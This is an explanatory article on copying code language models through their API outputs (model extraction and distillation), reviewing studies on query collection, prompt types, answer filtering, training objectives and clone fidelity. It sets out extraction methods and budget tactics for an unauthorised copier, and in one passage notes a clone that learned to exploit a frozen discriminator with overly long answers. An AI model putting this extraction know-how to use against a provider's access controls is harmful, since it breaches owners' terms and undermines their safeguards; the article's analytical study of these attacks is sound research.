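# Copying code language models through their outputs: how well clones reproduce synthesis, translation, summarisation and other coding tasks

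## What it means to copy a code model through its outputs

A code language model is a statistical language model that takes source code as input, produces it as output, or does both. Programmers use such models to write functions from a description, translate old programs into another language, explain unfamiliar code and look for faults. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) define the term broadly enough to include both CodeBERT, a research model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-4, a general-purpose system that also writes code.

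Most users of commercial models reach them through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer, usually for a price per token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, carried out the first systematic study of copying code abilities through such an interface. They point out that the owners share only the generated content, which keeps the architecture and training data confidential. This is called black-box access, and it also hides the weights and the probability that the model gave to each token.

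Some services reveal more than others. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank how much a user might see of the output of a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list. The user gets only the winning label at the lowest level, confidence scores for some or all labels at higher levels, and the raw numbers behind those scores at the highest. A code API that returns only text belongs near the lowest level.

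Each answer is nevertheless a usable training example. Someone who sends N prompts to a model M ends up with N pairs of prompt and answer, and can train a second model M′ on them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the training step as a search for the M′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), for i = 1 to N

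Here xᵢ is a prompt and L is a penalty that grows as the two outputs become more different. M is the victim model and M′ is the clone, which papers also call an imitation model, a surrogate or a student. A budget usually caps N, the number of queries, because queries cost money and large numbers of them attract attention.

### Extraction and distillation

Model extraction means building a clone of a model by querying it without its owner's permission. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, with or without permission. The original model is usually called the "teacher" when its owner agrees.

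Distillation and model extraction once looked more different than they do now. In classic distillation, the student learned from the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, which shows how likely each alternative was as well as which output was most likely. Outsiders rarely have that information. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) identifies two handicaps for the attacker: the victim's training data is unknown, so queries tend to fall outside its distribution, and most APIs withhold the probabilities. The meaning of "distillation" has since widened. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), it now also covers prompting a strong model and training on the resulting pairs of prompt and output. An extraction attacker does the same thing, so a company shrinking its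 own model and a rival copying it can use the same training script.

Permission separates the two cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, gives the example of laboratories that distil their own models into cheaper ones, and objects to competitors who distil Anthropic's models in breach of its terms of service. The definition in Anthropic's later *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) refers to covert, industrial-scale campaigns to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. "Covert" describes how the copier behaves, not how the student model learns. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) likewise accept the technique and condemn unauthorised access.

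Whether unpermitted copying is theft is a separate dispute. Sokhansanj argues that it is not, because the copier never downloads weights or source code and mostly receives the kind of output any customer could get. On this view, the clearest legal wrong is using false accounts or other ways around access controls, since treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft would leave the concept of theft without a limit.

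Because permitted distillation and extraction use overlapping techniques, an experiment on distillation is also evidence about extraction, provided that the student model learned only from what an outsider could have collected.

### Code tasks by input and output

A clone may reproduce a code model well on one task and badly on another. Li and colleagues classify coding tasks by whether the input and output are natural language or programming language. They experiment on synthesis, translation and summarisation. The table adds repair, two tasks whose output is a label, and the work of coding agents, which act in many steps and read the result of each before choosing the next.

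| Task | Goes in | Comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Description | Code | "Decode a hex string '4a4b4c' to UTF-8" becomes `bytes.fromhex('4a4b4c').decode('utf-8')` |
| Translation | Code | Code in another language | Java `System.out.println(total);` becomes C# `Console.WriteLine(total);` |
| Repair | Faulty code | Corrected code | `range(1, len(a))`, which skips the first item, becomes `range(len(a))` |
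| Summarisation | Code | Description | A function that fetches a stored record, merges in new fields and saves it becomes "Patch a resource" |
| Clone detection | Two pieces of code | Label | A loop that adds up a list, and a call to `sum()`, get the label "equivalent" |
| Vulnerability detection | Code | Label | A C function that copies user input into a fixed buffer without checking its length gets the label "vulnerable" |
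| Agent work | A goal, then the result of each action | A series of actions | Given a bug report, the agent opens a file, edits a line, runs the tests and edits again |

The "clone" in "clone detection" is a fragment of code that duplicates another fragment. This older sense of the word is unrelated to cloned models.

The type of output affects both how much the copy can learn from each query and how to judge the copy. A yes-or-no label carries very little information but is easy to compare with another label. A generated function provides a whole worked solution but is harder to compare, because two functions can do the same job with almost no text in common. Agent tasks add a further difficulty because each action changes what the agent sees next, so two agents that act differently at the third step are soon responding to different inputs.

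### Three things a copy can aim at

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for copying classifiers. The easiest is task accuracy, which means the clone should give the correct label as often as possible on inputs drawn from the real task. For code models the broader term is task score, meaning how well the outputs match reference answers (usually written by people) or how often they pass tests.

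Fidelity measures a clone against the victim's answer instead of the correct answer. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a similarity function S, and tries to maximise the probability that S counts the clone's output and the victim's output as the same. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes the contrast as a choice of benchmark between the victim's output and the dataset's true labels. Jagielski and colleagues used only one similarity function, agreement on the label, and left others to future work. Comparing programs requires choosing another. Requiring identical text is too strict, requiring identical results on a handful of tests may be too lax, and overlap metrics such as BLEU and CodeBLEU, which score how many small pieces two texts or programs share, fall somewhere in between.

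Functional equivalence requires the clone and victim to agree on every input. They don't need identical weights, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. In the networks that Jagielski and colleagues consider, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Functional equivalence is still very hard to achieve. They prove that some two-layer networks of width 3k require on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values that one input feature can take (256 for an ordinary image pixel). Such a network can return zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space, which a querier can find only by luck. For a model that accepts any prompt, functional equivalence is best treated as a limit.

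Task score and fidelity come apart wherever the victim is wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the victim returns `year % 4 == 0`. That is wrong for 1900, because century years count only if 400 divides them. Two clones answer the same prompt:

```
Clone A:  return year % 4 == 0
Clone B:  return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
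```

Clone A behaves exactly like the victim on this item, so it also fails any test that includes 1900, while Clone B passes because it behaves differently from the victim.

Which clone is better depends on what the copier wants. Clone B suits someone who plans to sell a rival service or avoid paying for queries. Someone who wants to study the victim model's weaknesses offline needs Clone A, because an input that makes a faithful copy fail is more likely to make the original fail too.

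The two measures are also easy to confuse, because models that score well on a task will often agree. If victim and clone each label 90% of cases correctly, they must agree on at least 80% of them, even if the clone learned nothing from the victim. An agreement figure therefore means little without the accuracy of both models. This minimum doesn't apply to generated code, because two correct programs can share almost no text.

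Training also limits how closely a copy can match its victim. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small classifier of clothing images, giving the attacker every advantage, including the victim's exact training setup. Fidelity reached only about 93.4% on ordinary test images, against a base accuracy of 90%. It fell to 67.1% on images altered to mislead the victim and to 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the training data raised fidelity on the test images only to 93.7%. The exact numbers are specific to that small classifier, but the cause is general. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and the differences show most on unusual inputs.

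### From prediction APIs to code

Extraction first worked on models simple enough that an attacker could solve for their parameters. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's paid services. Both services returned a confidence value with each prediction. For logistic regression, a classifier that weights d input features, each confidence value gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover the model. Copying one Amazon model for recognising digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. The attacks still worked without confidence values, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

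Nobody can solve a large language model this way, and later work trained clones instead. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied text classifiers and question-answering models built on BERT, a public pretrained language model, for at most about $500 each. Even a clone trained on the victim's labels for random strings of words reached 90.1% accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences, against the victim's 93.1%. The method failed on a yes-or-no question task, perhaps because such answers carry little signal, though the victim there was also weak.

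Krishna and colleagues reported accuracy and agreement separately, and the clone did worse on agreement. On the nonsense queries used to copy a question-answering model, clone and victim overlapped by only 50.5 on a 100-point scale, which the researchers read as poor functional equivalence. But five victims that differed only in their random seed overlapped with one another by just 41.2 on queries of this kind, so the clone, though a loose copy, was closer to its victim than those victims were to each other.

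Wallace and colleagues extended copying from models that choose labels to models that generate text. They copied the English-to-German output of Google, Bing and Systran, and their clones came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on a standard news test. They then scored the clones against the victims' own translations. In a laboratory version of the experiment, clones scored between 63.2 and 69.7 BLEU against their victims, while two models trained on the same data from different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other. That baseline makes the result convincing because it shows how much similarity to expect from two models that learned the same task from the same examples, without either copying the other.

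Li and colleagues extended the method to code, on the new premise that an attacker can copy one ability instead of the whole model. A full copy of a commercial language model looks impractical, because a clone of similar size would itself cost a great deal to train and run. But a developer who only wants to translate Java into C# doesn't need the model's other abilities. The attacker therefore collects the victim's answers for that one task and trains a much smaller public model on them. The main victim in their study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had 175 billion parameters by their account. The clones started from CodeT5, with 220 million, and CodeBERT, with 125 million, so the larger was about one eight-hundredth the size of the victim. A local clone also spares its user from sending private code to an outside company.

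*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that copying a single skill still costs less than copying general instruction-following, which requires queries across many domains and therefore a larger data-collection budget. The paper treats the narrow attack as the more relevant threat, citing Anthropic's reports of campaigns aimed at reasoning, tool use and coding. Research on code models was slower to follow. A 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues covered 79 papers on attacks and defences for code models and listed only one, by Li and colleagues, under model imitation.

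The aim of copying a slice of this kind is a high task score. A developer who wants a C# translator gains nothing from reproducing the victim's mistakes, so Li and colleagues graded their clones against reference answers. But they also describe the clones as able to "replicate specialized code behaviors similar to the target LLMs", which is a claim about fidelity to the victim that comparison with reference answers does not test.

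## Collecting the victim's answers: prompts, examples and filtering

Li and colleagues took their inputs from public datasets and let the victim supply the answers. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Take an input, such as a Java function, from a public dataset and set aside the dataset's own answer.
2. Put a task instruction in front of it. For summarisation this was "Summarize the following code in one sentence".
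3. Send the prompt to the victim and record the answer.
4. Run an automatic check and discard the answer if it fails.
5. Store the input and the surviving answer as a training pair.

The clones of text-davinci-003 learned from one dataset's inputs but faced test items from another.

| Task | Source of inputs | Source of test items | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis (description to Python) | XLCoST | CoNaLa | about 2,000 |
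| Translation (Java to C#) | XLCoST | CodeXGLUE | about 10,000 |
| Summarisation | DualCODE | CodeSearchNet | about 8,000 |

Keeping the datasets apart simulates an attacker who has no access to data like the test set. It also allows a comparison with a control model, which starts from the same public model and trains on the same inputs, but with the original answers instead of the victim's. Any difference between the clone and the control comes from the victim's answers.

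Li and colleagues contradict themselves about where the inputs for synthesis came from. Their table of datasets lists XLCoST, but their text names CoNaLa, a set of Python solutions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. If the text were right, the clone would have trained on data from the same source as the test. The scores fit the table better, because the control reached 11.53 and a model trained on CoNaLa reached 24.21, a gap that would be hard to explain if both had learned from CoNaLa.

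### Three ways to ask

The plain prompt contains only the instruction and the input. The second type adds several worked examples, each an input with its answer. The third type asks for step-by-step reasoning over two requests. The first request ends with "Let's think it step by step". The second sends the resulting explanation back and asks for the final answer with a phrase such as "Therefore, the translated C# code is".

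Li and colleagues trained a separate clone on the answers from each prompt type. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with reference answers. They scored summaries with BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. CodeBLEU also compares code structure.

| Task and metric | Clone | Plain | Examples | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, CodeBLEU | CodeT5 | 23.39 | 23.67 | 24.84 |
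| | CodeBERT | 15.99 | 16.59 | 18.61 |
| Translation, CodeBLEU | CodeT5 | 36.31 | 72.19 | 34.64 |
| | CodeBERT | 37.13 | 68.58 | 34.68 |
| Summarisation, BLEU | CodeT5 | 10.95 | 17.72 | 12.25 |
| | CodeBERT | 9.80 | 14.09 | 11.51 |

The prompt made little difference to synthesis, but worked examples roughly doubled the translation score for both clones. The examples may have led the victim to translate more programs correctly, or to write C# that looked more like the C# in CodeXGLUE without translating much better. Either change would raise the CodeBLEU score.

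The control model's result suggests that the score depends heavily on coding style. The control learned from the same Java inputs, paired with XLCoST's own C# versions, and scored only 27.21. *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that these versions come from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same problem in up to seven languages. Most of that C# presumably works, so correct code in an unfamiliar style scores poorly on this test.

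Stray text around the code can also distort a score. Macedo and colleagues collected translations from eleven models and found that between 26.4% and 73.7% of the answers needed cleaning, often because they mixed code with explanations. Compared with compiling the raw answers, asking for a fixed format and extracting the code raised the average share of translations that passed their tests by up to six times, although the models were no better at translating. Stray text probably explains only part of the jump in the clones' scores, because the check in step 4 should have removed most answers that contained English sentences. The check could still have missed subtler habits, such as whether the victim returns a bare method or wraps it in a class.

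Li and colleagues don't state where the worked examples came from. They allow the attacker to build queries only from the input dataset, which implies that the examples came from XLCoST. But the control scored 27.21 with XLCoST's style, so it is hard to see how examples in that style made the victim's answers more like CodeXGLUE's. Examples from CodeXGLUE would easily explain the jump, but they would also give the attacker data that the experiment treats as unavailable.

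Other work gives little reason to expect such a large effect from examples. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Google's Gemini models on 30 pairs of programming languages. Adding 5 to 25 worked examples raised the share of translations that compiled by up to 8 percentage points and CodeBLEU by less than one point, even though the examples came from the same benchmark as the test items.

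The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that answers collected with examples were much better training data for this test. It doesn't establish that the clone translates more programs correctly, because Li and colleagues never ran the translations and report only the victim's best score across the three prompt types. Running the victim's answers to each type of prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

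The case that examples help by conveying the expected format is stronger for summarisation. Li and colleagues read the victim's answers and found that it wrote long, detailed summaries unless the prompt gave it some context. The reference summaries are short, and examples show the victim the expected length.

Asking the victim to reason step by step rarely produced any reasoning. Two of the researchers read 150 such answers for each task and found a meaningful rationale in 7 of them (4.6%) for summarisation and 13 (8.6%) for synthesis. The other summarisation answers gave only the final answer in place of the reasoning. CodeT5's small gain on synthesis, 1.17 CodeBLEU points over prompting with examples, is therefore hard to credit to reasoning. The second request may have helped by prompting the victim to revise its first draft. The gain came from the part of CodeBLEU that tracks how values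 pass between variables. That part makes up a quarter of the score and rose by about 8 points, enough to add nearly 2 points to the total, so the other parts must have fallen slightly.

Reasoning matters much more in recent work, where the student learns the reasoning itself. In *SERA* (2026), a study of coding agents, deleting the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 recorded work sessions, leaving only its actions, cut the student's score from 41% to 23%. Li and colleagues used reasoning mainly to get a better final answer from a victim that rarely wrote out its reasoning.

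A victim gives different answers to the same Java function depending on whether the prompt includes examples. A clone trained on the answers given with examples copies the victim's behaviour under that prompt, so a fidelity score means little unless it is reported with the prompt the victim received.

### What a larger budget buys

Worked examples cost money because the copier pays for their tokens in every query. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples on summarisation and stopped at five because the victim accepted at most 4,097 tokens per query, including its answer. The CodeT5 clone scored 14.20 BLEU with one example, 16.51 with two, 17.05 with three, 17.72 with four and 16.96 with five, while the cost rose almost fivefold from one example to five. Moving from three examples to four raised the cost by 38% and the score by 0.67 BLEU. The researchers recommend three, although their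 headline summarisation score comes from four.

Choosing a cheaper victim can save more. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, and clones trained on its answers scored about 93% as high as the original clones. Sampling settings had a smaller effect. Summarisation results were best at middling values of temperature, which controls how readily the model picks unlikely tokens, and of a related setting that limits which tokens it can pick.

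More queries also helped, but with diminishing returns. On synthesis, a CodeT5 clone trained on the answers to 5% of the queries, or about 100 prompts, scored 42% above the control, and one trained on the full set scored 115% above. The first 100 prompts added roughly 5 CodeBLEU points, and the remaining 1,900 added 8 to 9.

That curve comes from a small model tested on short snippets. Larger students trained on harder problems can benefit from far more data. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 28,904 competitive programming problems, most of them posed many times, and trained students on up to 736,712 answers. Scores were still rising with the largest training set. Adding new, varied and difficult problems produced the biggest gains, which suggests that a copier with a fixed budget should query a wider range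 of problems before asking for more answers to the same ones.

### Checking answers without running them

The check in step 4 depends on the type of output. Li and colleagues discarded summaries shorter than 3 tokens or longer than 256. They checked code with Tree-sitter, a parser that supports many programming languages and reports syntax errors. It can handle incomplete fragments, which a compiler usually rejects.

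Few answers failed the filter on synthesis (2.4% to 4.6%) and almost none on summarisation (under 0.2%). On translation, the parser rejected 28.6% of the answers to plain prompts, 27.0% of those with reasoning and 20.7% of those with examples, but it also rejected about 17% of the reference answers. Li and colleagues blame the format of the task. The victim translates single functions, and a function cut out of its program loses information that the parser may need. If the same effect applies to the victim's answers, well over half of the rejections have little to do with translation quality, and the filter discards usable training pairs that the copier has paid for.

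There is little evidence that this check helps. Li and colleagues measured its effect only on summarisation, where it shortened training by 35% for CodeT5 and 15% for CodeBERT and lowered scores by up to 4%. The shorter training times are puzzling, because the filter removed fewer than 0.2% of about 8,000 answers, or 16 at most. Training stopped automatically when a model stopped improving, so ordinary variation between runs may explain the difference. Li and colleagues did not report the same comparison for translation, where the filter removed the most.

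Repairing the format can save answers that a parser would reject. Macedo and colleagues combined a formatting instruction with a simple pattern search and recovered source code from 92.73% of answers on average. The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) reports that telling models to leave out explanations is ineffective. It instead scores each line by whether it looks like code or prose.

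A parser cannot detect wrong behaviour. The faulty leap-year function `year % 4 == 0` is perfectly good Python and would pass.

### Checking answers by running them

Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, can catch such errors. But they require code that runs on its own and has clear inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues considered this requirement too strict for the snippets in their datasets.

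In *Personalised Distillation*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2023) asked the teacher model, ChatGPT, to invent 20,000 small programming tasks with solutions, and then five test inputs per task. They ran each solution on its inputs and recorded the outputs as the expected results. Of these tasks, 14,880 had usable inputs, and 10,172 solutions ran on all five.

This procedure halves the data, but it removes only code that crashes, so code that gives wrong results stays in. The expected outputs come from the teacher's own solution, so that solution always passes, and the tests measure agreement with the teacher. If ChatGPT had written the faulty leap-year function and 1900 had been among the inputs, the test would have recorded 1900 as a leap year, and a correct function would fail while a copy of the mistake passed.

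By 2026, testing for correctness had become routine. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes the standard pipeline as generating new solutions from the finished teacher and training the student on the correct ones. It is less clear how much the filter contributes, and two studies from 2025 at first appear to conflict on this.

Ahmad and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on three selections of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Trained on 151,251 answers that passed their tests, the model solved 47.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming. It solved 52.3% when trained on the same number of failing answers, and 54.1% when trained on the full unfiltered set of 445,618. The failing answers came from harder problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correctness from that of difficulty.

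Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, removed that difference by giving both students the same problems, one with passing solutions and the other with failing ones. The student trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. The researchers also found that using more than two tests lowered scores, because stricter filters discarded a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Keeping solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than keeping only those that passed every test. A language model had written those tests, and they were unreliable. When junior programmers wrote new tests for a sample of the solutions, 49% of those that had failed the model's tests passed the new ones.

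Stricter filtering helps when the tests are better. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, used the tests that come with a public set of programming problems and compared training sets of 1,300 solutions each. The starting model solved 20.4% of held-out problems.

| Solutions used for training | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass every test | +5.15 points |
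| Pass at least half, but not all | +2.11 points |
| Valid syntax, but fail at least one test | −0.10 points |

The last row shows the risk of relying on a parser, although in practice a parser would admit correct answers along with the wrong ones. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions and found that the benefit rose in proportion to it. By that measure, the benefit of training on answers filtered only by a parser is roughly proportional to the victim's accuracy. However, the model in these experiments learned from its own solutions. A stronger victim's failed attempt at a hard problem may still contain methods that a weaker student lacks, as the results of Ahmad and colleagues suggest.

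Zhou and colleagues also found that hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the filter did almost no harm as long as enough remained to fill the training set. But someone buying answers from an API pays for every discarded one. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points from training on verified solutions instead of raw ones, but verifying 200,000 samples took 1.6 million generated answers, or eight per sample, and 24 million test runs.

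The copier can also use tests to choose its next queries. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the student model attempted each task first. When it failed, the researchers gave ChatGPT the attempt and the error message and asked for a working version as close as possible to the student's code. One student, with 6 billion parameters, failed about 6,500 tasks, and ChatGPT produced valid repairs for 3,250 of them for $5.50. After training on those repairs, the student solved 34.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, on the first try. It solved 32.4% after training on all 10,000 standard answers, and 31.7% after training on ChatGPT's own solutions to the same 3,250 or so tasks. The last comparison indicates that the form of the answer mattered as well as the choice of task.

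In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) ask the teacher for the smallest edit that makes the student's failed attempt correct, and collect new edits as the student improves. The method needs only the text of the teacher's corrections, so it works with black-box access. When they replaced the small edits with ready-made solutions, their measure of how well the student kept its existing abilities fell from 0.916 to 0.744.

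Both methods raise the task score by training the student on data that differs from the victim's usual output. The student learns from corrected versions of its own code, which the victim would not have written if asked to solve the problem from scratch. To copy the victim faithfully, the student would need to train on solutions the victim wrote from scratch, including the ones that fail.

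## Training the clone: objective, starting model and coverage

The copier trains the clone on the collected prompts and the victim's answers. The general formula from Zhao and colleagues does not specify the penalty L. For L, most copying experiments use sequence-level distillation, which trains the clone to reproduce the victim's answer one token at a time.

Let yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂ and so on be the tokens of the victim's answer to prompt xᵢ. Training adjusts the clone's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

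L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, yᵢ₁, …, yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁; θ)

The loss for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability that the clone assigns to the victim's next token, given the prompt and the victim's answer so far. The loss is 0 when P is 1, 0.69 when P is 0.5, and 4.6 when P is 0.01. Training on human text uses the same loss, so cloning changes only the source of the text.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method for machine translation, with full access to the teacher. Their objective covers every output y that the teacher might produce, weighted by the teacher's probability q for it:

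−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x), summed over all y

Here p is the student's probability. Nobody can list every possible output, so Kim and Rush keep only the most likely one. They approximate it with beam search, which extends several promising outputs in parallel. The sum then reduces to −log p(ŷ | x), where ŷ is that single output, the form given in *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023). Black-box copying uses the same formula, but an API usually returns a random draw from q instead of the most likely output. Several draws for the same prompt approximate the full sum more closely, but each draw requires a query.

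### What the missing probabilities would add

Suppose a victim model has generated `for i in range(` and is about to produce the next token. The table uses invented numbers to compare two clones.

| | Victim | Clone C | Clone D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of `n` | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of `len` | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability of `1` | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Penalty if the copier sees only the answer `n` | | 0.69 | 0.69 |
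| Penalty if the copier sees all the victim's probabilities | | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Clone C is the better copy, but the penalty on a single answer doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the probability of `n`. With the full probabilities, training would immediately push Clone D towards `len`. (Even a perfect copy would incur a penalty of 0.90, because the victim is uncertain.) With text alone, the copier learns about `len` only from the three answers in ten that use it.

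Even an open model's probabilities may be unusable. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

Training a clone on text alone, without the original model's word probabilities, may reduce its accuracy only modestly. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) copied GPT-3.5-turbo when its API still returned probabilities for candidate words. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a clone that used the probabilities scored 75.9% and one that used only the text scored 76.0%. Both learned from just 64 queries, so the comparison is weak evidence about large-scale copying.

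### Training on the clone's own answers

A second weakness of sequence-level distillation is that the clone is trained to continue the victim's text but in use must continue its own. An early mistake can leave it with a partial program unlike any it saw in training. Two later methods therefore let the clone write its own answers during training, and they need a way to grade those answers without the victim's probabilities.

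Liang and colleagues' method, LoRD, makes the clone rank its own attempts. In each round the clone writes two answers to a prompt, and the method checks how the probability of each has changed since the previous version of the clone. The answer that gained more counts as preferred (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). The loss then compares the rejected answer with both the preferred one and the victim's:

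log [P(y⁻) / P(y⁺)] + clip(log [P(y⁻) / P(victim's answer)])

Both terms fall as the rejected answer becomes less likely. The clip limits the second term's influence, and without that term the clone would soon be learning mainly from its own attempts. When neither attempt is good enough, the victim's answer replaces y⁺. The gains over plain imitation were small. With 16 queries, LoRD raised BLEU from 17.3 to 19.6 on Finnish-to-English translation and from 24.5 to 24.9 on Czech-to-English, and it made no clear difference to summaries of ordinary text. Liang and colleagues also report "fidelity", which they define as the clone's score against reference answers divided by the victim's. This ratio doesn't measure whether the two models give the same answers.

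Chi and colleagues' method, GAD, adds a second model, the discriminator, that learns to tell the clone's answers from the victim's. The discriminator D scores each answer and trains to minimise −log σ(D(victim's answer) − D(clone's answer)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The clone trains to raise D's score for its own answers, which serves as its reward. Both models keep training together. When the discriminator was frozen instead, the clone soon learned to exploit it, earning high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Chi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200,000 chat answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. With GPT-4o as judge, the GAD clone scored 52.1, a plainly trained clone 50.6 and GPT-5-Chat itself 51.7.

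The plainly trained clone nevertheless shared more word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD clone did, so the more faithful copy depends on the similarity function. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) benchmarked six extraction methods and likewise found that rankings change with the metric. Chi and colleagues measured chat, where style matters a lot, but a program can have the victim's style and still fail its tests.

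### The sceptical result of 2023

In early 2023 several groups announced that small public models trained on ChatGPT's answers performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from conversations that users had already posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. Coding made up 16% of the prompts that the researchers sorted by hand.

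About 70 crowd workers compared the clones' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best clone's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The comparison excluded coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably.

On automatic tests of coding (HumanEval) and of factual and general knowledge, by contrast, broad imitation did not improve on the starting model and sometimes lowered the score. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger starting model did.

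Gudibande and colleagues found that the clones had learned how ChatGPT writes. They compared the clones' answers with ChatGPT's on the same prompts, and used a second answer from ChatGPT to show how similar the answers could be.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before training | Clone, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
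| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures, the clone resembled ChatGPT's style almost as closely as ChatGPT resembled itself, but it was no better at the tasks and scored poorly on them. A similarity score can therefore be a misleading guide to task performance. It can also be low when a clone performs well, as with the clone that corrects its victim's leap-year function.

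Narrow imitation worked far better than broad imitation. ChatGPT generated 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on the Natural Questions test. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 on that test before training on these and 27 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training the same model on the broad collection instead lowered its score to 15. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish general from targeted extraction.

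Gudibande and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, on perhaps a thousand times more text than the imitation data contains, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. A small dataset spread over every subject therefore can't make up for a weak starting model. They conclude that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a much better starting model or an enormous and more varied dataset. Thin coverage alone is a less convincing explanation for the HumanEval results, since one prompt in six concerned code, though helping with code in conversation differs from completing a function, which is what HumanEval tests.

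The narrow code clones that Li and colleagues built in the same year fit this account. CodeT5 and CodeBERT had already learned from large amounts of code, and each clone had only one task to learn. But Gudibande and colleagues never tested narrow imitation on code, and their findings on style suggest that the clones' scores may overstate how well they learned their tasks, because overlap metrics reward the right form, which imitation transfers most easily.

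### What reasoning traces changed

Imitation can now improve a model's competitive programming, despite the earlier finding that it doesn't improve coding, provided that the victim returns its reasoning and the copier can collect a great many examples. In 2023, ChatGPT returned only a finished answer. Open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also return a reasoning trace, the often very long working that comes before the answer, and a student model can train on both.

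Ahmad and colleagues compared students trained on their 736,712 DeepSeek-R1 answers with students trained on two smaller public collections. The scores are the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Training data | Examples | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | about 17,000 | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| OpenThinker | about 114,000 | 25.5% | 54.1% |
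| OpenCodeReasoning | 736,712 | 51.3% | 61.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 65.6%. The three collections differ in content as well as size, so the table overstates the effect of quantity alone. It does suggest that a small student needs more data than a large one, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed the biggest collection to approach the 32-billion-parameter model's result with 114,000 examples. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the full set reached 59.4%.

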